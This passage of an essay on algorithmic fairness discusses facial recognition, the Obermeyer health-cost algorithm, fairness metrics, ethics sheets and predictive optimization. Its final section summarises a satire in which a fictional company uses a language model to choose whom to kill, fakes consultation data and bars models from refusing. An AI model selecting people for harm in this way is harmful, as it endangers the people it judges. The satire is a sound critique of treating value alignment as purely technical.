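One of his examples is Baltimore, where the police used facial recognition to identify people who took part in the unrest after the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who was fatally injured in police custody. Suppose 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people attend a peaceful protest, and the police have photographs of all of them. If a program recognises 90% of the white protesters and 60% of the Black ones, raising the second figure to 90% would equalise the true positive rates and allow the police to identify 300 more Black protesters. If the police were using the program to find missing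 children instead, the same improvement would help them find 300 more children.

Hassein argues that whether a group loses out from lower accuracy depends on what happens to people when a program recognises them, whereas most discussions of fairness assume that it does. Angelina Wang, a computer scientist, similarly told Canada's parliament that police could use a program in racist ways even if it worked equally well for every skin tone (openparliament.ca, 2022). The activist Malkia Cyril, quoted in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*, said that nobody should aim to make such an invasive technology easier to use against people of colour. Williams, in *Fitting the description*, argues that researchers should first ask whether some of these systems should exist at all.

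In 2026 federal immigration agents in Minnesota used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they encountered and search for them in government databases. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the whole enforcement operation led to 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes it as a surveillance dragnet that reached citizens as well as immigrants. A more accurate app would be less likely to mistake a citizen for someone else, but it would also identify more of the people agents wanted to arrest. Someone who supports the arrests would count that as a success, so the disagreement over the app is mainly about immigration enforcement.

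### The harm of mistaken identity

The main reply to Hassein is that inaccurate facial recognition also harms Black people. Brian Brackeen, then head of the facial recognition company Kairos, wrote in 2018 that programs need more images of people of colour to identify them properly. Gizmodo Australia quotes his warning that misidentification could lead to "wrongful conviction, or far worse". Brackeen's company sold the technology, but the danger he described is real.

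Police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking because of a false facial recognition match. Video footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. False matches, which were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities, led staff to confront innocent customers and search an 11-year-old girl. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

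Better programs would have prevented some of these mistakes, but so would more careful police officers. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers for treating possible matches as enough to justify an arrest rather than as leads to investigate.

Hassein is concerned about people whom a program correctly recognises, and Brackeen about people whom it mistakes for someone else. A developer could partly address both concerns by requiring a closer resemblance before the program reports a match, which would reduce both false and true matches. More training images could reduce false matches while increasing true ones, which would address Brackeen's concern but not Hassein's.

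Police forces may not want a stricter program. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British forces successfully argued to keep using a version of the national database's program that they knew was biased. They had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

Poor accuracy is also an unreliable form of protection. Officers can act on a false match, and, as Hassein acknowledged, any advantage from being hard to recognise would probably be temporary because programs improve. His second premise also does not hold for every use of the technology. British police can use it to identify missing people and the dead, and Black families benefit when the police find a missing relative or the right suspect in a murder. Hassein's argument is strongest where a correct match is likely to lead to mistreatment,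 as it would for the peaceful protesters. In such cases, forbidding the use, as European law does for some biometric systems, is a better remedy than relying on the program to fail.

### When cameras recognise Black people more often

A March 2026 Cambridge University study examined cameras that Essex Police use to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The cameras were significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than participants from other ethnic groups, according to Computer Weekly. Many people had expected the opposite after *Gender Shades*. The cameras were also more likely to identify men than women. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said an offender who walked past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black.

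Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police had paused its use of the cameras after the study. The force soon decided to resume after updating the software and revising its policies.

The cameras recognised Black people on the watchlist more often than other people on it. This was worrying because recognition could lead to a police stop. If recognition were a benefit, the same gap would have favoured Black people. The gap would have closed if the cameras had missed more of the Black people on the watchlist or found more of the others. Missing more people might let a violent man escape, while finding more would lead to more stops. Choosing between these options requires a view about who is on the watchlist and what the police will do when they find them.

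The campaign group Big Brother Watch made both kinds of objection. In its *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026), head of research Jake Hurfurt said that mass surveillance with live facial recognition has no place in a democracy, but that if the police were going to use it anyway, the public should at least expect it not to be racially biased. These positions are consistent, because someone can oppose a practice and still want it to be as fair as possible while it continues.

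An objection based on errors can weaken when the errors are fixed. Hassein suggested that activists demand a ban on police use of "such unreliable surveillance technologies", but that description would not cover a reliable program, which would worry him more. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) opposes police use of the technology "whether it is fully accurate or not", so better software would not make the objection obsolete. This position is harder to defend because it requires explaining why the police should not have a tool that correctly identifies suspects.

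## What fairness tests can reveal about a task

A failed fairness test can be better evidence about a task than a passed one. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, its system for profiling welfare applicants, partly because of bias test results, but passing the tests would not have shown that the city should profile applicants. The strength of the evidence from a failed test depends on why the system failed, which the metric does not show.

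Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, describe formal definitions of fairness as "diagnostics first and foremost". A failed fairness test is a reason to look for a problem, but it does not identify the problem, and a passed test does not rule one out. Narayanan and his co-authors similarly think, in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that unequal error rates can be a warning that a whole decision-making process discriminates, but that nobody should treat equal rates as a constraint to satisfy.

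American regulators meant the four-fifths rule as a guideline for spotting possible discrimination in hiring, but Abebe and colleagues report that some practitioners now enforce it strictly while overlooking other kinds of bias. Suppose a firm hires 50% of male applicants and 39% of female applicants. The women's rate is 78% of the men's, below the required 80%, so the firm fails. If it hires a few more women and reaches 40%, it passes, but it may never find out why it was hiring women at a lower rate.

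### How a fair predictor can fail

A failed test does not always mean something is wrong. Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a perfectly fair predictor can fail almost every fairness criterion, even when the groups have the same base rate.

In his example, everyone receives a coin at random, correctly labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A program uses the labels as risk scores and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. Suppose the proportion of heads in each of these groups exactly matches the chance on the labels.

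| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Flag rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The program violates demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though it ignores which room people are in and we could not expect any other method to predict the coins better. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, the program satisfies only calibration. Whichever room people are in, a score of x means the coin has a chance x of landing heads.

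Hedden says that rewards could be attached to the predictions, in reply to the objection that nothing can be unfair here because nothing depends on them. If everyone flagged received £10, room A would get £120 and room B £100, but nobody would receive less because of their room.

In Hedden's example, being in room B does not affect which coin someone has, whereas race and sex can affect a person's schooling, income and chance of arrest. Hedden accepts this difference, and also accepts that failing one of the other criteria may be some evidence of unfairness. His example shows only that such a failure isn't proof. An auditor who finds a gap has to ask what caused it, much as Nathanson treated arbitrary death sentences as evidence that courts could not tell who deserved to die.

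Hedden also separates the predictor from its use. He says a perfectly fair algorithm could have a "blatantly nefarious" purpose, so even calibration would not show that its task was acceptable.

### A health programme that predicted costs

The best-known case in which a disparity exposed a fault in a task comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Such algorithms score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

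In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, along with the patients' bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of patients' care.

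| Average per patient per year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score (percentile) | 52 | 50 |
| Cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They saw doctors less often as outpatients and went to emergency departments nearly twice as often. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in spending to unequal access to care. An algorithm that predicts costs will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if its cost predictions are accurate.

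Different fairness tests give very different impressions of this algorithm. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the patients selected automatically, so they were roughly 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. A test of demographic parity would have suggested that the algorithm favoured them, and enforcing parity would have cut their share of automatic selections to about 12%. A test of calibration for costs would have shown little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains.

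Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem when they tested calibration for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That would move the programme much further from demographic parity.

Calibration is the only criterion that Hedden's argument does not rule out, and the algorithm satisfied it for the quantity it predicted. An auditor who did not question the target variable would probably have approved the algorithm. The researchers found the fault because they had a separate measure of what the programme was for.

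The fault was in one layer of the task, the target variable. Hardly anyone objects to the goal of helping very ill patients or to the action of giving them a nurse, but cost was the wrong thing to predict for that goal. The choice was understandable, since sicker patients tend to cost more and health systems want to limit spending. If a health system's real goal had been to save money, predicting costs would have been easier to defend, and the disparity would have been a reason to question the goal.

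The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a correction. A version that predicted a combination of health and costs reduced the bias by 84% according to HealthExec and 86% according to Chicago Booth.

Even the corrected version might not choose the right patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, and a comparison by race does not test this assumption. The comparison also would not have revealed the original fault, the use of cost to measure need, if Black and white patients had had the same access to care. Cost would still have understated the needs of people who avoid doctors, but those people would have been equally common in both groups.

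Researchers now call this kind of fault label bias, and some have built tools to find it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests one, AEquity, on the same problem and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses. A person still has to propose the alternative targets. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* simply tells developers to ask whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs, a question they could ask without having found any disparity.

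### Gaps that reflect different base rates

Some large gaps are not evidence that a task is unethical. Suppose a program detects cataracts without making any mistakes, and that 40% of people over 75 have them but only 5% of people under 50. The program will flag 400 of every 1,000 older people and 50 of every 1,000 younger ones. This eightfold difference is much larger than the gap in the health programme, but the program is offering operations to exactly the people who need them. Equalising the rates would require missing cataracts in older people or diagnosing them in younger people who don't have them.

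An auditor needs to know whether the recorded base rates are accurate to tell such a gap from a fault in the target variable. A surgeon can check for cataracts by examining the patient. Crime is harder to measure because researchers usually have to rely on arrests. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence this year, and the police arrest half the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates will be 5% and 2.5%. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would flag people in the first neighbourhood at twice the rate, and its developers could wrongly claim that it merely reflected a difference in offending.

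A real difference in base rates can also have an unjust history. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and an investigation found that Black people were less than half as likely as white people to have the service where they lived. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan suspects that segregation and differences in income explain the pattern, and he considers it unjust for the company to perpetuate them. But he thinks no fairness definition can settle how much of that history a retailer has to make up for, and that the public should decide.

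In such cases, the best response may be to change something other than the algorithm. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could exempt them, but then the charge would reduce traffic less. He would rather keep the full charge and cut poor people's taxes. He admits that this may be politically impossible, and that people who design an algorithm often control nothing else. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook that Narayanan co-wrote, likewise concludes that technical fixes are only a small fraction of the measures needed against discrimination.

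### Disparities between systems and places

An audit of one system also misses differences in who has to face it. For example, employers use the video interviews mainly for low-paid jobs. Narayanan describes other automated personality tests that are games. An applicant might have to decide how long to wait before popping a virtual balloon, which has no obvious connection with working in a shop.

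Suppose 1,000 people from poor families and 1,000 from rich families are looking for work. In the first group, 700 apply for jobs that require them to play the game, compared with 100 in the second, and the game rejects half the players from each group. An auditor would find a rejection rate of 50% for both. But 350 people from poor families would have lost a chance at a job because of the game, compared with 50 from rich families. An employer that audited only its own applicants would miss this difference.

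Where officials use a system can also matter. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Research that Narayanan cites traced the gap to differences between counties rather than bias in the scores. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while judges in racially mixed cities changed their decisions less. Within a single county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. Someone who audited only the scores, or only one county, would not have found the cause.

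To detect these disparities, researchers would need to compare employers or courts with one another. This could still be a comparison between groups, so the limitation comes partly from where auditors look. But even a complete comparison would show only who has to play the balloon game, not whether employers should use it.

### Narayanan and Mitchell on fair algorithms

*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, pairs Narayanan's chapter on fairness with "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the editors, Mitchell argues that fair algorithms are a morally important aim but impossible in principle, and that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair".

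That claim is compatible with making algorithms fairer, just as hospitals have good reasons to prevent as many infections as they can even though they cannot prevent them all. Hedden would probably reject the stronger claim that no predictor can be fair, because he thinks the program that reads the coins is fair. But unlike most AI systems that judge people, that program does not have to learn about them from the records of an unequal society.

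Narayanan has a more basic doubt. He thinks people make a category error when they call an algorithm fair because of its statistics. A category error attributes to something a property it cannot have, as when someone asks how much Tuesday weighs. In his view, only the whole decision-making process can be fair or unfair, including the institution, its staff, the people it judges and the society around them. The algorithm's error rates are only loosely connected to what eventually happens to those people.

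He gives several reasons why researchers and campaigners focused on the algorithm anyway. It gave computer scientists a neat mathematical problem, and it let lawyers apply established discrimination law to something new. Journalists found that readers immediately understood a story about racial bias, whereas a lack of proper appeals is less likely to cause outrage. Companies could accept the criticism because they could answer it with technical changes.

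Narayanan's main example is hiring. He argues that employers often have no good way of telling who will do a job well, and that automated screening helps them avoid admitting it. He calls making the software fair "a bandage for a bandage", because the software covers up a broken hiring process and making it fair leaves that process unchanged. He sees the same pattern in welfare, where the political scientist Virginia Eubanks has argued that automation distracts from a failed approach to poverty.

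Narayanan would rather study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, organisations where software and officials make decisions together. Researchers would ask how an organisation chose its goals, whether a different policy would do more good for the same money, and whether people can get an explanation of a decision and appeal it. He calls the question of which systems anyone should build at all vitally important but "somewhat blunt". He thinks many useful reforms lie between adjusting a model and abolishing it.

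He is right that a fair process needs more than a fair algorithm, as the Kentucky judges show. But an algorithm's statistics are sometimes quite closely connected to people's lives. In the health programme, a high score automatically identified a patient for extra help, and changing what the algorithm predicted would have changed who got it. The researchers found this by comparing groups. Narayanan can accept this, since he also regards error rates as useful diagnostics. His objection is strongest against people who stop looking for unfairness once the error rates are equal.

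Mitchell and Narayanan therefore disagree less than their chapter titles suggest, and the editors describe both as sceptics. They differ over what would count as success. If someone did build a perfectly fair algorithm, it would meet Mitchell's aim, but Narayanan would still ask what the institution was doing with it.

### Whether audits distract from the task

A stronger criticism is that audits make matters worse by taking attention away from the task. Abebe and colleagues give the example of a college that equalises admission offers between groups, which might become a substitute for the harder work of improving schools in poor neighbourhoods. They also quote Kevin Haggerty, a scholar of surveillance, who noticed that opponents of security cameras kept objecting that the cameras did not work. He wondered whether these opponents would be "thrilled" if the cameras did work, and thought their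 argument was encouraging better surveillance. A critic who says only that a facial recognition program is biased also risks encouraging better surveillance.

The main reply is that audits have forced corrections. Narayanan cites Amazon, which scrapped a CV-screening program after finding that it was biased against women, and a British police force, which changed a risk tool because it was flagging too many people from poor areas. He credits such corrections to public scrutiny, backed by legal action where necessary. He also says they have been few, and that most injustices involving algorithms do not have such a simple remedy.

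Audits can also lead people to question the task. Companies improved their facial recognition programs in response to *Gender Shades*, but opposition to the technology continued. Abebe and colleagues report that further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict it, and several American cities banned the police from using it. Some campaigners had argued from the start that even an accurate program would be dangerous, which may be why the improvements did not satisfy them.

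Something similar happened with homelessness in Los Angeles, though without a fairness audit. The city's system for ranking homeless people could only allocate existing housing. But the mayor's office drew on the system for a 2016 strategy report, and more funding for low-income housing followed. Examining how officials ration something can make a shortage obvious.

On the other side, Narayanan notes that companies selling hiring software have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding any outside check on whether their products work. He also thinks it has been much harder to get organisations to offer proper appeals than to reduce disparities. Both observations fit the theory that audits are a distraction, but there are other explanations. Appeals require staff, so organisations might resist them just as much without audits. A company that advertises an audit may have gained customers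 without preventing any reform.

Very little evidence shows whether audits delay deeper reforms. Narayanan says that many scholars assert or imply that small improvements have this effect, but that it is "hard to test empirically". A researcher could compare places that require audits, such as New York City, with similar places that do not, and see which later restrict the systems themselves. But a city that requires audits was probably already more willing to regulate technology. If it later banned some hiring software, the audits might have helped bring about the ban, or they might have delayed it.

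## Methods for assessing a task directly

A direct task assessment is a review of whether a system should do its task at all, before or apart from how evenly it performs across groups. For example, before a college predicts which students will drop out, someone can ask whether it should use the predictions to push those students out. Answering that question doesn't require data on race or sex. Researchers have proposed several forms of assessment, which differ in who answers the questions, when they answer them and whether anyone can stop the project.

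### Ethics sheets

In *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, Mohammad (2021) proposes that researchers survey the ethical problems of a task before they build systems for it. Developers already write datasheets to describe datasets and model cards to describe finished models. Mohammad thinks both are useful, but the people who write them have an incentive to make their own work look good, and they usually write them too late to decide against building anything.

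He uses "task" to mean anything people may want to automate with AI, such as guessing someone's personality from what they say. He wants researchers to ask whether there is credible scientific evidence that the task is possible, how people could misuse it, and how automating it would affect society. They can answer these questions before anyone trains a model.

His template lists 50 considerations: 10 on the design of the task, 13 on data, 8 on method, 10 on impact and evaluation, and 9 on privacy and social groups. Only a few concern differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Others concern who benefits from automating the task and what harm a system can do when it works as intended.

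Mohammad published a full ethics sheet in 2022 on recognising emotions in written text. It separates tasks that people tend to lump together. He finds it especially problematic to claim to determine a writer's state of mind, which is private and hard to identify reliably. Inferring which emotion the writer is trying to convey is a more modest aim. He also considers some uses, such as military intelligence and education, particularly controversial.

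Anyone can write an ethics sheet. People who already work on a task know it well but may have blind spots, so Mohammad also wants contributions from other disciplines and from the people the technology affects. He prefers several competing sheets for each task to a single authoritative one. He warns that large community efforts tend to include only ideas that everyone accepts and that don't threaten the powerful.

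An ethics sheet rarely gives a verdict, and Mohammad mostly leaves the decision to the developer. The template recommends caution about uses that affect people's health, livelihood or freedom, unless someone can make a clear case for them. He also defines a task so broadly that one sheet on emotion recognition could cover both a therapist's app and a police interrogation tool. To judge either, someone would have to add the goal, the action and the institution.

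### Questions for a feed that passes every parity test

The hypothetical social media feed described earlier raised average use from 40 to 70 minutes a day, and an auditor found no gap between women and men on any measure. The company would need to find out much more to address some of Mohammad's considerations.

| Consideration in the template | Facts that a table of gaps lacks |
|---|---|
| Why automate | What users gain from the extra half hour, and what the company and its advertisers gain |
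| Wellness and health | How many users lose sleep, and whether the ranking causes it |
| Manipulation | Which kinds of posts keep people watching, and whether users would choose them on reflection |
| Participatory design | Whether users, including teenagers, had any say in what the feed maximises |
| Harms when the system works as designed | What happens to the heaviest users when the predictions are accurate |
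| Contestability and recourse | Whether users can turn the ranking off, and whether it stays off |
| Privacy and personal control | What the company records about people, and whether they can delete it |

The company could look up some of these facts, but others require an experiment. Suppose it keeps another 2,000 randomly chosen users on the old feed, and 30% of them would rather use it less, compared with 45% on the new feed. The new ranking would be responsible for about 15 percentage points of the dissatisfaction, or about 300 of its 2,000 users.

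The template gives the company a reason to look for this number, but no way to decide whether 300 is too many. A company could also answer "why automate" by writing only that users get more relevant content. Asking for specific facts, as in the right-hand column, makes it harder to give such a vague answer.

### A presumption against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should bear the burden of proof. Predictive optimization is the paper's term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about them on the prediction. For example, a college might predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count as predictive optimization, and neither does training a model to imitate the college's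 admissions officers.

Their opening example is an imaginary American state, West Dakota, that stops using age to decide who can drive. Applicants of any age can get a licence if they pass a driving test and a model predicts that they are unlikely to have an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10% more of them. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so some families move house to improve their children's chances of getting a licence. Teenagers who pass start to think they are safe drivers and take more risks.

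To find real examples, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 documents, including news reports, research papers and descriptions of data science competitions. They identified 47 possible cases and chose eight that were widely used, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to assess. These systems predict pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the researchers also read more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems and selected seven critiques.

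| Critique | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Setting higher bail for a defendant can make reoffending more likely |
| The target variable is not what people care about | Students' ratings are a biased measure of how well a tutor teaches |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Some courts use a risk tool where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
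| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Changing the algorithm cannot fix group disparities | Tackling sexual harassment may do more for women at a company than adjusting its hiring model |
| Proper appeals use up the savings from automation | Defendants cannot correct errors in the criminal records that COMPAS uses |
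| People change their behaviour to suit the system | Applicants fill their CVs with words from the job advertisement |

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all seven critiques in all eight systems. The evidence was uneven, and for the life insurance tool it was partial on every critique, which they attribute to secrecy and a lack of research. They were likely to find some evidence in every case because they drew the critiques from past controversies and chose systems with enough documentation to criticise. They compared predictive optimization with other kinds of automation, but did not apply the seven critiques to human decision makers such as judges, who also find crime hard to predict.

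From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude on their project page that any such system is illegitimate by default unless the developer shows how it avoids the flaws. They provide a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each critique, for developers to answer before deployment, and argue that developers without satisfactory answers should not be allowed to go ahead. Activists and journalists can put the same questions to a company or a city. The earlier draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version makes the milder claim that it fails "on its own terms".

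A task needs stronger justification when a government rather than a company carries it out, when people cannot avoid the decision, when the consequences are serious, or when the decision imposes a burden such as jail rather than offering an opportunity such as a university place. A travel agency, for example, needs little justification for predicting who wants a holiday and sending them advertisements.

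The rubric works well for exposing systems that do not do what their sellers promise, but less well for judging goals. Wang and colleagues mention that a developer's aims can conflict with society's, for example if the police want to issue more speeding tickets and the public wants safer roads. But they measure legitimacy mainly against developers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and they deliberately leave out calls to overhaul whole institutions, since no single decision maker could act on them. The system used by the government that detains people with cataracts would fall outside the rubric, because it detects a condition people already have instead of predicting their future. Wang and colleagues would not conclude from this that the detention is acceptable, since they say that systems outside their definition can also be illegitimate.

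### Legitimacy before fairness

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, is about whether it is morally justifiable to automate a decision at all. It argues that people should settle this before they discuss fairness between groups, because debating how a fundamentally unjust institution distributes its decisions is at best a waste of time and at worst makes the institution look respectable.

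According to the chapter, a decision can be arbitrary because officials apply their rules inconsistently, or because they have no good reason for the rules. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary. Three kinds of automation cause different problems here:

- **Turning existing rules into software** makes decisions consistent but removes discretion. One assessor, filling in a form that helped decide who got a state-funded carer, recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.
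- **Imitating past human judgements** can reproduce them for the wrong reasons. A program may match teachers' essay grades by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, whether or not the essay makes sense.
- **Learning rules by predicting an outcome**, which is predictive optimization, gives a clear reason for each rule, but the reason is only as good as the choice of outcome.

Accurate predictions do not always justify a task. Many American states limit how much car insurers can consider events such as the death of a spouse, even though the resulting financial hardship may make a claim more likely. Legislators evidently thought it wrong to charge people more for a misfortune they could not control.

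For decisions with serious consequences, the chapter requires decision makers to show that the system is accurate in use, give people a way to change or challenge decisions, and explain how the target variable serves "goals that all stakeholders can agree on". It exempts cases where little is at stake for the individual, such as a bank's search for stolen credit cards, where the bank bears most of the cost of its own mistakes.

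A workable standard is that people could accept the goal as proper for the institution pursuing it, even if they would prefer a different decision in their own case. Requiring everyone to agree with the goal would be too strict, because a tax evader may never agree to the goal of catching tax evaders. Newman's plan to raise his university's retention rate would fail this standard, since students do not enrol to improve that rate.

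### Purpose at the start and later

The philosopher Annette Zimmermann argues for a similar priority in *Stop Building Bad AI* (2021). Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* lists the essay with the summary that justice requires people to think "above all about purpose". In an interview for Princeton Engineering's *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused* (2021), she advises people to intervene "early and often". She says that as soon as developers start designing a system, they should ask what the automation is for and whether they need to predict this particular thing. They should also stay willing to withdraw the system once they see how it affects people.

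One of her examples is software that scores a person's beauty by measuring the distances between their facial features. She accepts that such tools may be reasonably accurate by their own standard, but sees no good reason to have them. One tool left dark-skinned faces out of its ranking of the most beautiful people it had assessed. Correcting this would make the ranking more even, but the software would still present symmetrical faces as better.

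The case against beauty-scoring tools alone is fairly weak, because nobody has to get a beauty score. Zimmermann also worries about what else the tools' makers can do. Megvii, whose Face++ software can score beauty, worked with Huawei to test a "Uighur alarm" that would identify members of a persecuted minority in China. This is a weaker reason to oppose beauty scores than to oppose the alarm itself, because many harmless uses of facial analysis rely on similar methods.

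Zimmermann's example of school grades is stronger. When the British government cancelled final exams during the COVID-19 pandemic, an algorithm set grades partly from each school's past results. About 40% of grades went down, and working-class students and students of colour did especially badly. Students protested in the streets, and the government abandoned the algorithm. According to Zimmermann, the students complained that they had no chance to prove themselves. A student at an expensive school could have made the same complaint, so lowering grades equally across schools would not have answered it.

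Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review gives reviewers more leverage than any of these proposals, because researchers in participating programmes cannot receive their grants until they have completed the review. They describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines works with them to improve the plan. Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the review's first year, when it covered an AI grant programme. All the researchers who responded were willing to use it again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. With so few responses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Even so, influencing some designs is a better result than only getting researchers to complete a form. The panel mainly works to improve projects, so these results do not show how often it would reject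 one.

### Vague questions and disputed answers

Nobody can measure a task's benefit to society as precisely as a false positive rate. Moore (2019), in *AI for Not Bad*, argues that people use the phrase "AI for social good" too vaguely for it to be much help in judging a project. A review that asks only whether a task is good could have the same problem.

Reviewers can partly avoid this by asking narrower questions, such as whether teenagers sleep less when a company randomly assigns them to a feed, instead of whether the feed is good for them. Fairness metrics are also less objective than they look, since someone has to choose the metric and decide how large a gap to tolerate. However, evidence cannot settle some disagreements. Two people could agree on how often a risk tool is right and still disagree about jailing someone for a crime they have not committed.

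Narayanan suggests a different approach to such disagreements, drawing on "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom thought that officials find out what they value by choosing between specific policies. They could not, as people tend to imagine, first agree on their values and then look for the policy that best serves them, because how much people care about one value depends on how much of another they would have to give up.

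Suppose the managers of the invented feed say that users' well-being comes first. They then have to choose between three versions.

| Version | Average daily use | Users who would rather use it less | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 70 minutes | 45% | 100 |
| Ranked feed with a reminder to stop | 55 minutes | 35% | 90 |
| Chronological feed | 40 minutes | 30% | 65 |

If they choose the reminder, they give up 10 units of revenue to reduce dissatisfaction by 10 percentage points, but refuse to give up another 25 units to reduce it by 5 more. They therefore value each point of reduction at between 1 and 5 units of revenue, a range they probably could not have given in advance. Their choice also means that they do not always put well-being ahead of revenue.

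Narayanan's example is COVID-19 vaccination. One study estimated that giving scarce vaccines to the most socially active people first would save far more lives than starting with the oldest. Someone who had always said the aim was to save lives might hesitate, because this would reward people for socialising and vaccinate the frailest last.

This makes it harder to review a task before anyone builds anything, because reviewers may not yet have specific options to compare. Narayanan suggests that people may have to discuss values while they build and test a model. But by then an organisation has spent money and may be reluctant to stop. Reviewers can reduce this problem by sketching several options at the start, including doing nothing, and comparing them again when they have results.

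### Matching a community's preferences

People's choices show what they value, but those values can be wrong. *Slurry-as-a-Service*, Hong and colleagues' update of the mulching satire, is about a fictional company that asks communities what they want and builds those values into AI. The company's product, ValueMulch, uses a large language model to choose whom to turn into slurry. The company aims for pluralistic alignment, a real research goal of making models reflect the values of different groups.

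The company collects 10,378 entries from 32 communities, then compares the rate at which the model selects each group with the rate the community prefers. If a community wants to mulch 40% of its elderly people and the model selects 41%, the error is 0.01. The paper gives these errors for three communities.

| Community | Dissidents | Elderly people | Immigrants | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
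| B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

These numbers do not even measure parity between groups. A community that wanted to kill all its dissidents and nobody else could get a perfect score. The company also tests its models on a set of 4,000 scenarios and certifies the models that pass, though it admits that the set "does not measure moral correctness".

The company also rigs the consultation by discarding complaints and replacing them with computer-generated survey answers. It reports no complaints from the people it has mulched, who are dead and cannot complain. It also worries that a community opposed to mulching might get a model that refuses to do it, "which we never want", so communities can choose who is killed but cannot reject the killing altogether.

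An honest consultation would include that option, but including it would not be enough to show that the task is acceptable. If 90% of a community voted to mulch the other 10%, the vote would accurately record what people wanted, but the killing would still be wrong. Hong and colleagues say in a note that they do not regard all alignment work as evil. They are criticizing the idea that choosing values is a purely technical problem. The satire shows why a survey cannot settle whether a task is acceptable when the people who answer are not the ones who will suffer, but it is not evidence that real projects ignore objections.

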